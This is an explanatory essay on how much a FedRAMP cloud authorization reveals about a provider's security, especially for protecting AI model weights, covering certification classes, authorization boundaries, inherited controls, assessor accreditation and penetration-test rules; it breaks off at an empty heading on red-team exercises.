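# How much a FedRAMP authorization shows about a cloud provider's security

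## What a FedRAMP authorization claims, and who makes the claim

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the United States government's program for reviewing the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. In a cloud service, a company runs the computers and customers use them over a network. Some companies rent out bare servers, while others sell finished applications such as email. FedRAMP covers only unclassified information and excludes national security systems. When a service passes the review, the program lists it on a public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace, as holding a FedRAMP authorization, which the program's June 2026 rules call a "FedRAMP certification". Roughly 660 services appear to have held one in July 2026, based on a test message from FedRAMP (2026) that 652 services answered and 10 did not.

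FedRAMP authorization also matters outside the civilian agencies. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that the Pentagon requires its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards. AI companies have also begun to obtain certifications for their chatbots. Readers may therefore see authorization used as evidence for a much stronger claim, that a provider could stop a foreign government's hackers from stealing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

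### A review that agencies can reuse

In December 2010, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began requiring federal agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible, according to *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. At the time, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, so a provider with ten agency customers could face ten reviews, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirement differently.

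The Federal Chief Information Officer set up FedRAMP in a memorandum of 8 December 2011 to stop agencies from repeating one another's security assessments. Under the principle "do once, use many times", a service is assessed once, and later agencies reuse the resulting package of documents. Each agency still decides for itself whether to run the service, though people have since confused that decision with the shared review.

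Congress put the program into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which placed it inside the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing. The Act also told OMB to write new guidance, which OMB's director issued in July 2024 as memorandum M-24-15, replacing the 2011 memorandum. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024) gives the program's purpose as increasing both the adoption and the secure use of commercial cloud services. Young wanted the Marketplace to grow from about 300 services to "many thousands". This double purpose matters to anyone who treats the authorization as evidence, because the office that checks services also has the job of getting more of them into use.

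### From application to use

Four parties take part in an authorization. The provider builds the service and writes the documents. An assessor, a private firm accredited by the program, tests the service; the provider chooses and pays the firm. The FedRAMP office at GSA reviews the result. The authorizing official, a senior person at an agency, has the power to accept the risk of running a system there. A FedRAMP Board of senior technology officials supports the office and sets requirements. In May 2024 it replaced the Joint Authorization Board, whose name is on many earlier approvals (Edwards, 2024, *OMB Establishes FedRAMP Board*). Under Young's memorandum, the new board does not take part in individual cases.

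Suppose a company sells software for sorting legal documents, and a federal department wants it. The company describes how its service meets each requirement and hires an assessor, who tests the service and writes a report. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Playbook* gives the order of the remaining steps. The department reviews the package, the parties go through the assessor's report together, and the company makes the required fixes. The department's official then signs an authorization to operate (ATO), and the FedRAMP office does its own review only after that.

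On the "agency path", the first customer may already be running the service before FedRAMP has reached any finding. One Microsoft product, GCC High, spread through the government for years without such a finding. On the "program path", the FedRAMP office assesses the service without an agency sponsor, and the program's director signs the authorization. Once the authorization exists, a second department can use the package, consider its own use of the software and sign its own authorization to operate (ATO).

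A FedRAMP authorization means less than an ATO, despite the similar name. In an ATO, a named official accepts the risk of one system in one agency, with that agency's data and settings. The statute defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a service "has completed a FedRAMP authorization process". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains the new name, "certification", by saying that far too many people, in and out of government, believed the authorization was a blanket acceptance of risk for the whole federal government. The Marketplace switched its labels to "certification" on 4 May 2026, some weeks before the rules appeared.

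The authorization does have one legal effect, the "presumption of adequacy". An agency must presume that the security assessment in the package is good enough for its own ATO at or below the authorization's level, as long as the provider keeps up the monitoring the program requires. According to Young, the agency can overcome this presumption in two ways, by showing a "demonstrable need" for further security requirements or by finding the package "wholly or substantially deficient" for the purpose. If it then does more work and issues a new authorization, it must document why the old package fell short.

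This presumption determines who has to do extra work when somebody has doubts, which is useful to a government with hundreds of buyers and little staff. But it adds nothing to the evidence in the package. Congress could have attached the same presumption to a careless review, and agencies would still have had to honor it. Outsiders have no such duty, so they have to look at the review itself.

### Levels, baselines and classes

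Agencies sort their systems by the harm that would follow if information leaked, was altered or became unavailable. The federal standard FIPS 199 sets out three impact levels, which GAO summarizes. At Low, the harm to the agency's operations, its assets or individuals would be limited. At Moderate, it would be serious, such as significant operational damage or financial loss. At High, it could be "severe or catastrophic", and the usual examples are systems for law enforcement, emergency services, finance and health.

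Each level has a baseline, a set of security requirements that the provider must meet. FedRAMP calls these requirements controls; one example is multi-factor login for administrators. The controls come from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current baselines are called Rev5, after the catalogue's fifth revision. FedRAMP issued them in 2023 with 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High, counting the catalogue's enhancements to its basic controls.

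None of the three definitions mentions an attacker. A High rating means that a loss would be terrible and that the provider therefore had to meet more requirements. It doesn't measure whether those requirements would stop an amateur hacker, a criminal gang or an intelligence service. Threats do influence the choice of controls, though this doesn't make the rating a measure of resistance to attack. Young's memorandum directs the program to tailor its baselines to the most salient threats, with help from the government's civilian cyber defense agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

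The 2026 rules replaced the levels with four certification classes. The table shows each class's historical label and what FedRAMP presumes the class is adequate for. A compensating control is a safeguard that the agency adds to make up for a missing one.

| Class | Earlier label | Rev5 controls (2023) | Presumed adequate for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready (a preliminary status) | none of the three baselines | Pilots, testing, uses with negligible risk |
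| B | Low | 156 | Most Low systems; some Moderate or High ones with compensating controls |
| C | Moderate | 323 | Most Low or Moderate systems; some High ones with compensating controls |
| D | High | 410 | Most systems at any level, especially with compensating controls |

The pairing of impact levels with classes is only approximate, and FedRAMP warns agencies against treating it as one-for-one. An impact level describes the harm at stake in an agency's system, while a class describes how much information a provider has promised to supply about its service, and how often. FedRAMP stresses that classes do not show how secure a service is. It adds that the providers of many services with "world-class security programs" will pay only for Class A or B, to keep government prices in line with commercial ones.

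Lawyers who follow the program closely still read the classes in the way FedRAMP rejects. The client summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* describes them as the level of security that the service will provide. That reading is understandable, because on the same page FedRAMP lets agencies use the classes to gauge quickly how much a provider has invested in security capabilities. A higher class probably does go with better security on average, since a provider has to spend more and show more to get it. A low class is poor evidence that a service is weak, and that inference fails more often than the one from a high class to good security.

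### Two routes, and the dates that bind them

Rev5 is the older route, and most existing certifications were granted through it. The provider documents each control in the baseline, and the assessor tests them. FedRAMP now describes the result as a point-in-time assessment that rests mainly on a review of filed paperwork. That description is not neutral, because FedRAMP is promoting a successor to Rev5, but it is the issuer's own account of the evidence behind most of its certifications. The 2026 rules loosen Rev5 in places. FedRAMP removed most of the values it used to prescribe within the controls and expects providers to set their own. It also replaced the plan of action and milestones, the provider's dated list of pending repairs, with a list of accepted weaknesses. New Rev5 applications must follow the 2026 rules from 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop accepting them after 11 June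 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until "at least" 31 December 2028. Crowell & Moring's client alert *Time for a Change* (2026) lists that date as the end of Rev5, which is firmer than FedRAMP's wording.

The newer route, 20x, dates from March 2025. It is built around Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes that the provider must show and keep checking, largely by automated means. The aim is to measure what the service does instead of reading long descriptions of it. FedRAMP records that by September 2025 a first pilot had produced 12 authorizations at the Low level from 26 submissions. The regular route opened in August 2026 for Classes A, B and C. All new 20x applications have had to follow the 2026 rules since 4 July 2026, and services that already hold a 20x certification must do so from 1 January 2027. According to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*, the last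 grace periods under either route end on 1 February 2028, when a service that still falls short loses its certification. The 2026 rules expire by the end of 2028, so providers will have to move to a later edition before then.

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered agencies to repair software flaws according to the risk they pose, and in response FedRAMP moved up the deadline for its new rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities by about half a year. The rules become mandatory for every certified service on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. A certification that a provider shows a customer in December 2026 may therefore still rest on monthly scanning, which most Rev5 providers practice and FedRAMP already considers "insufficient".

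The AI search company Perplexity received the first full 20x certification in Class C in the autumn of 2026. In early November, Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted seven full certifications in Class A and none yet in B or D. OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot certification in Class C, and an Anthropic product was among nearly 100 in the pipeline. The final rules require more assurance than the pilots did (MeriTalk, *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*), and since 21 October the Marketplace has marked which certifications are pilots.

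Class D under 20x is still only proposed. FedRAMP published draft requirements for a pilot on 15 October. Under an earlier proposal, providers applying after the pilot would first have to hold Class C for six months without corrective action. FedRAMP calls the step from C to D "a significant jump". For now, a provider that wants the highest class needs Rev5 and an agency sponsor. The November 2026 notices change little for commercial companies. Their main addition is a pilot for a Class G, which is for services that FedRAMP describes as "provided by government for government".

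### Does FedRAMP vouch for security?

Officials disagree about this, and their disagreement affects how much the certificate shows about a provider's security. In 2024 Young wrote that FedRAMP "must be an expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. She wanted it to examine complex architectures and encryption schemes and to verify that controls work as intended, and she allowed for expert "red teams" that imitate an attacker. She also left it to the program's director to decide how much risk is acceptable in a service that bears the FedRAMP name.

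Two years later, GSA described a much narrower role for FedRAMP. It told ProPublica that the program's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is ..." but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide that for themselves. Eric Mill, who co-wrote the 2024 memorandum and used to run cloud strategy at GSA, objected that FedRAMP's job is to protect the public when the government shares its data with cloud companies. He said nobody expects the program to call itself a "paper-pusher" after a security failure.

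GSA's reading has better support in the texts than Mill's reply suggests. The statutory definition refers to a completed process. Young's own memorandum says that an authorization is not an endorsement and leaves agency heads responsible for their security under federal law. This also makes practical sense, because whether a service is secure enough depends on what data an agency will put into it and how the agency will configure it, and FedRAMP cannot know either. The memorandum's passage on recognizing outside security certificates even lets the program accept some security risk to reduce the burden on providers.

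Under the presumption of adequacy, an agency may presume that the assessment is sound because FedRAMP has reviewed it. But GSA says that FedRAMP passes on the information so that the agency can judge. Each can leave the scrutiny to the other, and if neither looks hard, only the assessor, whom the provider pays, has examined the service closely. ProPublica reports that agencies often lack the people to review services thoroughly themselves. It also reports that FedRAMP, which granted 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025, has about two dozen staff and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Some people who have worked for FedRAMP told the reporters that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA responds that it has strengthened oversight through "significant reforms".

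For someone weighing a certificate today, GSA's modest account of its role seems the safer one to assume. The agency may have had a motive to play down that role, since reporters were asking about a case that had gone badly, but the program's 2026 rules, written for providers and agencies in general, similarly describe the classes as a measure of information supplied. A small staff with a growing queue can also check that a package is complete far more easily than it can examine a provider's encryption in detail. Some reviews surely go deeper, but an outsider can't tell which ones from the certificate alone.

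On that reading, someone who guards model weights can learn something from a FedRAMP certification, but much less than the label suggests. The provider has submitted an account of its service, together with whatever testing its route and class require, and the program has found the material adequate for agencies to base a decision on. Agencies choose a level based on the harm that losing federal information would cause. The theft of a model's weights would hurt the developer, and perhaps many other people, even if no agency lost any information. Concluding that a state's hackers could not copy the weights requires further premises. The most basic is that the weights are inside the system the assessor examined. The others concern what the assessor tested, what the provider left unrepaired and what such attackers can do.

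## Which system the authorization covers, and which controls are inherited

A FedRAMP authorization covers one service, and the provider may run many other systems that no FedRAMP assessor has looked at. The authorization boundary marks which components, people and connections are covered. Someone who guards model weights needs to know which copies are inside the boundary. They also need to know who operates the controls there, because a provider may rely on one or two other companies for a large share of them.

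### How the provider draws the line

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every "information resource" that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Information resources include equipment, software and outside services. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Standard* defines "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability in context. The provider decides which resources meet this test, and those resources are by definition the service that FedRAMP certifies.

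The rule follows the same timetable as the other 2026 rules, but providers that already hold an authorization have until the first independent assessment they start after 1 January 2027 to comply. For about a year, readers will therefore see both traditional and newer boundaries.

FedRAMP wants scopes to exclude components that don't affect the service's security. In an earlier draft, it wrote that resources that neither handle nor affect federal information "should be excluded from FedRAMP assessment". This is sensible for a program that protects government data, since a wider boundary would cost the provider money and benefit the agency little. But the test depends entirely on federal data, and a thief can copy a model without accessing any of that data.

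Servers that use a copy of the model's weights to answer federal employees' questions handle those employees' data, so they almost certainly belong inside the authorization boundary. A training cluster, the group of machines on which a developer builds a model, normally holds no federal customer data. One could argue that it belongs inside too, because someone who tampered with the training could plant behavior that later leaks or corrupts an agency's files. That argument is reasonable, and a careful provider might accept it, at least for the systems that deliver finished models to the government servers. But it applies only to tampering, so it is no reason to include a spare copy of the weights in research storage, even though theft of that copy would hurt the developer as much as theft of the one on the government servers.

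### From the Marketplace listing to the diagrams

The Marketplace listing is the easiest place to start, but it gives little information about which system an authorization covers. The listing for ChatGPT gives the type, path and class of its pilot certification and a count of one ATO, none of which shows where the servers are.

A list of included services is more useful. Google Cloud publishes one for the 20x certification of Gemini for Government, its AI package for agencies. The nine services on it include the BigQuery data warehouse and the NotebookLM Enterprise research tool. Readers can assume that a Google service missing from the list is outside that certification, though another may cover it.

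What an authorization covers can depend on the region as much as on the product. Agencies can use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, Bedrock is authorized at High in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud regions for government work, but supports only Moderate in Amazon's ordinary US East and West regions. Amazon also authorizes each Claude model separately in GovCloud, so the High authorization there covers only some Claude models.

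The detailed evidence is in the documents that the provider submits. A boundary diagram shows the service's components and the connections that cross the boundary, and data-flow diagrams show where federal data is sent and stored. In its playbook for agencies, FedRAMP (2025) gives contradictions between these diagrams and the written security plan as an example of what reviewers may send back for correction. The assessor must also validate the boundary and the data flows, so the provider isn't the only source for the scope. Some 20x packages have no such diagram. After its second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) reported approvingly that several providers had shown their scope in clearer visual forms.

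Outsiders usually have to request the authorization package. OpenAI (2026) directs agencies to an online portal that holds its assessment scope and its description of who is responsible for what. A reader who gets access should look for the storage that holds the model weights and for every connection that leads out of the boundary.

Three kinds of material in a package can look more covered than they are:

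- Third-party resources, such as an outside monitoring service. The provider must document how it uses each one, why, and what reduces the possible harm to federal data. That is a duty to describe the resource, and the assessor may never have tested it.
- Components that the service needs in order to run but that lie outside the tested boundary. FedRAMP's playbook treats these as risks for the agency to accept.
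- Supplements about the provider's other systems. The 2026 rules allow them, on condition that the provider marks them clearly as separate from the certified service. A provider could describe its research cluster in such a supplement at length without extending the certification to it.

### What usually stays outside

FedRAMP excludes software that agencies install and manage on their own machines, which typically includes mobile apps and desktop clients. An authorization can therefore cover only part of a product. For example, agencies use Claude for Government through a desktop app, while sign-in and the model's computations run inside the authorized environment.

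Whether most other systems fall inside the boundary depends on how the provider interprets "likely". The corporate network, with its email, personnel records and ordinary laptops, usually stays outside. So do the systems on which engineers write and test code, unless they can reach federal data or change the running service. An administrator's laptop is a harder case because the administrator may be able to log in to the protected servers. Many companies put a guarded gateway between the two and draw the boundary there. Support tools such as ticket systems also tend to stay outside, at least until a customer's data appears in a ticket. Attackers have started intrusions in outlying systems like these and then moved inward.

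For an AI company, the largest exclusion from the authorization is its commercial service. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026) says that the government product runs in an isolated environment, while Claude Enterprise runs on Anthropic's commercial infrastructure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes a similar split. Programs that call OpenAI's models under the certification must use a separate government address. OpenAI cannot convert an existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, so it has to move the users to a new one. The government version had fewer features and searched a stored copy of the web instead of the live one.

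### Inheritance, layer by layer

Few software companies own data centers. Suppose that the company from the earlier example, which sells software for sorting legal documents, builds its product on another firm's platform, and that the platform runs on servers rented from a large infrastructure provider. The platform and the infrastructure already hold authorizations. The company's own authorization then builds on theirs:

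1. The infrastructure provider guards the buildings, logs visitors and protects the machines from fire and water. Its assessor tests these controls.
2. The platform firm marks the physical controls as inherited and refers to the infrastructure provider's authorization. It adds controls of its own, such as patched operating systems and central logging, and its assessor tests those.
3. The legal software company inherits the guards from the infrastructure provider and much of the patching and logging from the platform. It remains responsible for its own code, its employees' accounts and the way it stores documents.
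4. The department that buys the software inherits most of what lies below, and adds its own user accounts and settings.

Inheriting controls saves a great deal of repeated work. It probably also improves security on average, since a large infrastructure provider is likely to guard a building better than a startup would. However, the assessor of the legal software normally accepts the authorizations of the underlying services without repeating their tests, so a mistake in the infrastructure review carries over to every product built on that infrastructure. A long list of satisfied controls may also contain rather little information about the company selling the product.

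Claude for Government is an example of this layering. Palantir, a data analysis company, announced that Anthropic would join FedStart, which lets other firms run their products inside Palantir's accredited environment. FedScoop reported at the time that Google Cloud would host the application. Anthropic states that the product has its High authorization through a Palantir service and that Schellman Compliance did the assessment. The Marketplace also lists the product under Palantir's name. The authorization is therefore evidence first about Palantir's environment, then about the infrastructure under it, and about Anthropic's own practices only where Anthropic's staff and code are part of the service.

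### Inherited, shared and customer-run controls

An inherited control is one that a lower layer performs completely, such as guarding the data center. A shared control needs work from more than one party. Multi-factor login is often shared, because the provider builds the feature and the agency must turn it on and enroll its staff. The agency alone handles a customer-run control, such as deciding which employees may open a case file. FedRAMP's guidance on scope includes a government platform, AMPS, that supplies patching and security services while agencies manage the applications they put on it. FedRAMP calls this a "shared responsibility model".

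Providers complete a Control Implementation Summary, a table that marks whether the provider performs each control, inherits it, shares it or leaves it to the customer. A customer responsibility matrix describes the agency's part in each control. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined ten authorization packages at four agencies and found that the summaries identified the responsibilities at all four, although three of the agencies had gaps in their security plans. It also found that FedRAMP's guidance on responsibilities was not always clear. The summaries don't show whether each party does the work assigned to it.

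Key management is a good control to follow through the layers. Only someone with the right key can read encrypted data, so encrypted storage is only as safe as its keys. FedRAMP (2026) requires the key management control, SC-12, even in Class B.

In the legal software example, the infrastructure provider runs the service that creates and stores keys, ideally in tamper-resistant hardware. It cannot know which of its customers' programs should read which files, so the customers decide. The platform firm gives each application separate keys and stops one application from using another's. The software company must assign a key to every store of documents, let only the necessary programs use it, and withdraw access when an employee changes jobs. The department may be able to control a key itself. Google, for instance, tells agencies that use Gemini for Government to configure customer-managed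 keys, access rights and audit logs according to their own policies.

All of these parties can truthfully report that they manage keys and still leave a serious gap. Suppose an old service account, a login that programs use, can still decrypt every client's documents. The infrastructure provider has documented access rules as the customer's responsibility. The platform firm assumes that the software company reviews its own accounts. The software company never touches the key hardware, so it has marked the whole control as inherited and reviews nothing. The department sees a control marked as met. The account stays open, even though each assessor may have tested and passed part of the control.

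A careful reviewer could catch this by comparing the software company's table with the platform's and checking that every task left to a customer has a named owner. An agency is less certain to check its own part this way, because agencies typically implement and test their customer controls just before the ATO and, according to FedRAMP's playbook, may do so after it.

A customer-managed key protects the customer's own files and wouldn't normally encrypt the model weights, which serve many customers at once. The developer or the company hosting the model holds the keys to the weights. An outsider therefore needs to know which party's entry for SC-12 covers the weights, and whether the assessor tested the control for the weights or only for the encryption of customer data.

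### What the AI companies have certified

The table gives the position in November 2026. Vertex AI is Google's counterpart to Bedrock, and Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.

| Offering | Status | Class or level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Certified under the 20x pilot | C (Moderate) |
| OpenAI: API and Codex in AWS GovCloud | Authorized, by OpenAI's account | High |
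| Perplexity: Enterprise and API Platform | Certified under the full 20x rules | C |
| Anthropic: Claude for Government | Authorized through Palantir | High |
| Anthropic: Claude on Bedrock in GovCloud, and on Vertex AI with Google's government controls | Authorized through the cloud host | High |
| Anthropic: Claude Enterprise | In process under 20x | None yet |
| Anthropic: its own API | Not authorized | None |
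| Google: Gemini for Government | Certified twice, within Google Cloud's Rev5 boundary and under the 20x pilot | D (High) and B (Low) |

OpenAI describes its certification as 20x Moderate on its government page and does not mention the pilot there. Anthropic says it is seeking Moderate for Claude Enterprise, while FedRAMP lists the application's class as unknown. FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* shows that Perplexity's product held Class B from 1 February before moving up to Class C. According to Will, the new certification allows the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture to use the product.

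Google lists Gemini for Government twice, with very different evidence behind each listing, which could easily mislead a buyer. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* places the product inside the large Google Cloud boundary, certified since 2019 and assessed by the firm Coalfire, and also in a separate 20x package at Class B. For the 20x package, Google names FedRAMP itself as the independent assessor and limits use to publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity.

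The High entries for Claude and for OpenAI's tools in GovCloud depend on an environment that another company runs. Anthropic explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that AI models are "software components, not cloud services". Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025) reports that AWS GovCloud won the same High approval for Claude and for Llama, a family of models from Meta. The public can download Llama's weights, so the approval cannot have been a finding that the weights were safe from theft. The approval still matters for Claude's security because GovCloud's access rules and encryption protect whatever is stored there, and a thief would have to get past them to steal that copy of Claude.

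Neither the Marketplace listings for these products nor the pages where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their certified services mention training clusters or research storage. This omission alone would be weak evidence that the authorizations exclude those systems, since public pages leave out many details and the full packages may contain more. But FedRAMP's scope rule is an independent reason to expect providers to exclude them. The program's early priority list for AI services also focused on customers. For ChatGPT Enterprise, FedRAMP recorded the required business features and a guarantee of data separation and protection.

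Google is the least clear case, because its certification includes the infrastructure under Google Cloud as well as its computing and AI services. A Google training job might run in a building, or even on machines, that the assessment covers. The building's locks and perhaps the hardware controls would then protect that job too. The certification would still not show which Google researchers can copy the finished weights, unless the package included their accounts and storage.

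The timing of model releases also limits what a government certification shows. Anthropic says that Claude for Government typically receives new models shortly after their commercial release, so Anthropic is already running a model's weights elsewhere by the time they reach the authorized environment. OpenAI likewise makes its latest models generally available in its government API. These choices make sense for customers who want current models, but they mean that a thief could usually target copies of the weights outside the authorized environment.

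### Four copies of the weights

To estimate how much protecting one copy of a model's weights helps, suppose a developer keeps four copies, one each in the certified government service, the commercial service, the training cluster and research storage. Using invented figures, suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The developer loses the secret if any copy is stolen. The chance that none is stolen that year is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so the chance of losing the secret is about 18.5%.

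Suppose the controls behind the certification cut the risk of the government copy from 5% to 1%, which is a generous assumption against a capable attacker. The chance that all four copies survive becomes 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 84.9%, so the total risk falls only to 15.1%. Even a perfectly safe government copy would leave a total risk of 14.3%. Cutting the risk of all four copies to 1% would bring the total down to 3.9%.

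The independence assumption is doubtful, because the same employees or login system may give access to several copies. Shared access lowers the total risk, but it can make protecting one copy even less useful. In the extreme case, a single weakness exposes all four copies together in 5% of years. The total risk is then 5%, and securing the government copy leaves it at 5% because the thief can still take any of the other three.

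The assumption of equal risks matters more, and dropping it could strengthen the case for the certification. If the government copy had started out weaker than the others, with a 20% yearly risk, cutting that risk to 1% would have reduced the total from 31.4% to 15.1%. This could describe a developer that had hosted its government service carelessly before the review. It seems less likely to describe companies that build their government service as a separate, more restricted version of a commercial one. OpenAI says its FedRAMP environments have additional access restrictions compared with standard ChatGPT Enterprise.

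Those added restrictions also affect how much the work of getting certified improves security across the whole company. Some of that work surely helps, since staff screening and training are hard to confine to one product. But an outsider can't count on a benefit for the other three copies without knowing which of the tested controls also apply in the commercial service, the training cluster and research storage.

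## What the assessor tests, and what the tests can miss

Most of the evidence about the parts of a service inside the authorization boundary comes from the assessor. Some assessors study the running machines closely, while others rely mainly on policy documents. Their methods are changing because FedRAMP now asks for more technical work than it used to.

### How a firm becomes an assessor

FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces the term "third-party assessment organization", often abbreviated 3PAO in older documents, to the program's founding memorandum of 2011. A firm seeking FedRAMP recognition first joins an inspection program run by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a nonprofit accreditation body. FedRAMP tells firms to expect to spend at least a year in that program. A2LA assesses the staff's technical competence and checks that the firm complies with ISO/IEC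 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, and with R311, a set of FedRAMP-specific requirements. If A2LA recommends the firm, FedRAMP decides whether to recognize it.

To keep its recognition, a firm needs a favorable A2LA review every year and a full reassessment every two years. FedRAMP (2026) also bars a firm from assessing a service within two years of giving advice on it, and treats work by unqualified staff as invalid. Firms must report foreign ownership or influence every year. A firm that loses its recognition twice can never regain it. A new rule, aimed at recognized firms that had not done any assessments, requires firms to complete at least two every two years.

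FedRAMP now accepts assessments only from recognized firms. Older certificates may be based on assessments by others, since FedRAMP (2024) let an agency use its own assessors if the agency's official attested that they were independent.

Accreditation is decent evidence that an assessment firm has qualified people and sound procedures. It shows much less about how thoroughly the firm tested a particular service. The provider chooses and pays the firm for that work, an arrangement FedRAMP defends as cheaper for taxpayers.

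### A Rev5 assessment, from plan to report

The assessor begins with a security assessment plan, which lists the controls to test, the test methods, and the attacks to try in the penetration test. A first assessment covers every control in the baseline. In later years, FedRAMP requires tests of only a core group, the controls affected by changes, and enough of the others that the assessor tests each control at least once every three years. Some test results supporting a current certificate may therefore be almost three years old.

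In a training course for the previous version of the baselines, FedRAMP wrote that assessments "quite frequently" deviate from the plan, for instance because the inventory or the schedule has changed. The assessor must list and justify each deviation, so anyone with access to the report can see which planned tests the assessor changed or skipped.

For each control, assessors can use three methods from NIST's SP 800-53A, the companion guide to the control catalogue: they examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test the system. Control AC-2, which covers account management, should catch the forgotten service account from the legal software example. Under its twelve lettered parts, the provider must, among other things, define which kinds of accounts it allows, require approval for new ones, disable accounts that nobody needs any longer, and review all accounts at a set interval.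 To assess the reviews, an assessor might read the procedure, ask the responsible administrator how it works in practice, and then check whether several accounts that the last review marked for removal still work.

If one part of a control fails, FedRAMP counts the whole control as failed, and the assessor marks it "Other than Satisfied". A provider that did eleven parts of AC-2 well but never reviewed its accounts would fail the control. A pass depends on the evidence the assessor chose to look at. If the assessor looked at 20 accounts out of 3,000, a pass means that those 20 were in order and that the procedure seemed to work. Assessors must record what they tested, how, and with what evidence, so a reader of the full workbook can tell whether they tested the control live or just read the policy.

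Vulnerability scans cover more machines but involve less human judgment. The assessor runs scanning software against the servers, databases, web applications and containers (packaged programs that run in isolation). The scanner normally logs in to each machine so that it can read software versions and settings that an outsider could not see. The scanned machines must match the provider's inventory exactly, and any mismatch counts as a finding. If a component can't be scanned, the assessor documents why and assesses it another way. Scanners mostly find already published flaws, or settings that differ from a known list.

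Each weakness from the tests and scans goes into a risk exposure table with a rating of High, Moderate or Low. But FedRAMP combines wrong configuration settings into one entry and puts the details on a separate sheet, so one line in the table can cover a great many wrong settings. The table also leaves out flaws in any authorized service that the cloud service runs on, because FedRAMP holds that underlying service's provider responsible for them. The assessor must, however, record outside services without an authorization as risks.

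An assessor may not recommend a service for its first authorization while a High risk remains open. The provider can fix the flaw, or the assessor can argue for a lower rating because other safeguards reduce the danger. The assessment report's summary gives the number of High risks the assessor lowered to Moderate, so readers can see how much of a clean result came from re-rating. Moderate and Low risks can remain open when the official signs the authorization.

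FedRAMP expects the report to go through several versions as the provider makes repairs, and advises the provider to review the final version before the agency's official receives it. The open risks in that version describe the system after those repairs. The list of risks corrected during testing may be more useful for judging the provider's habits. A provider that started with two High risks and one that started with forty can both end with none, but the second was running a much weaker system before the assessment.

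### The penetration test

In a penetration test, the assessor's staff try to break into the service with the provider's permission. FedRAMP (2022) requires the test to cover six attack paths. In these paths, a "tenant" is a customer's separate area of the service.

| Attack path | What the testers do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to corporate staff | Send deceptive emails to administrators and to managers who may influence them | The provider's filters must let the emails through unmarked |
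| Outside to the service | Attack its internet-facing addresses | The testers know all the addresses, and the provider switches off or bypasses blocking devices such as web firewalls |
| Tenant to management system | Use a customer account to try to reach the provider's administrative systems | The account has the highest customer permissions, and the test runs on the live service |
| Tenant to tenant | Use one customer's access to try to compromise another customer | The testers receive two full customer environments |
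| Mobile app to the service | Attack through the app | Omitted if the service has no app |
| Installed software to the service | Attack through programs on the customer's machines | Required if customers need those programs to use the service |

Some of these conditions make the test harder on the provider than a real attack would be. The testers don't have to discover the addresses or get past the web firewall, so they can use their limited time to look for the flaws behind it. But a provider that knows the dates and lets the testers' traffic through gets little practice at noticing an intruder. The third path matters most to anyone who guards model weights, because an attacker who got from a customer account into the management system might well reach the storage behind it.

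The email test ends earlier than a real attack because FedRAMP doesn't require testers to continue from the deceived employee's computer into the protected service. Testers count how many people open the message, follow the link and enter a password, and any data entered counts as a failure. The web page should tell the victim at once that it was a test, and the testers must destroy the passwords afterwards. Alternatively, testers can check whether an employee will run an untrusted script.

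An earlier version of the guidance came closer to this by requiring a simulated attack from inside the provider's corporate network. Coalfire, one of the assessment firms, says this attack was always a challenge to coordinate. FedRAMP dropped the requirement in 2022. Under the current guidance, assessors should still consider threats that include a malicious employee, a breach of the provider's management systems and foreign adversaries who move inward from connected networks. A conscientious assessor may therefore test such a route anyway, and if so, the penetration test report will describe the attempt.

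Before the test, the assessor and the provider agree in writing on the rules of engagement, which cover the targets, methods, dates, contacts and the pretexts that the deceptive emails may use. The agency's official must approve these rules. The testers must notify the provider's security officials and the agency's official as soon as they find a critical flaw.

The exclusions matter as much as the six attack paths. Testers may touch another company's systems only with documented permission, and they need not retest an already authorized service that the provider's product runs on. They also may not exploit the provider's relationships with customers, suppliers or partners, which FedRAMP leaves to the supply-chain controls. A provider can ask the agency's official to drop an attack path that might damage the live service, but the assessor may then record the gap as a High risk. FedRAMP also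 encourages providers to report proposed tests that seem "too severe".

FedRAMP sets no minimum length for a penetration test. Commercial tests usually last weeks, and the report must state when the work took place. The first test may be no more than six months old when the assessor submits the report, and a new one must follow at least every 12 months. The leader of the test team must have a recognized credential. FedRAMP refers assessors to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, from scouting a target to carrying data out. FedRAMP acknowledges that testing every method is not feasible for every service, and it relies on the assessor to choose which ones to test.

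### The red-team exercise

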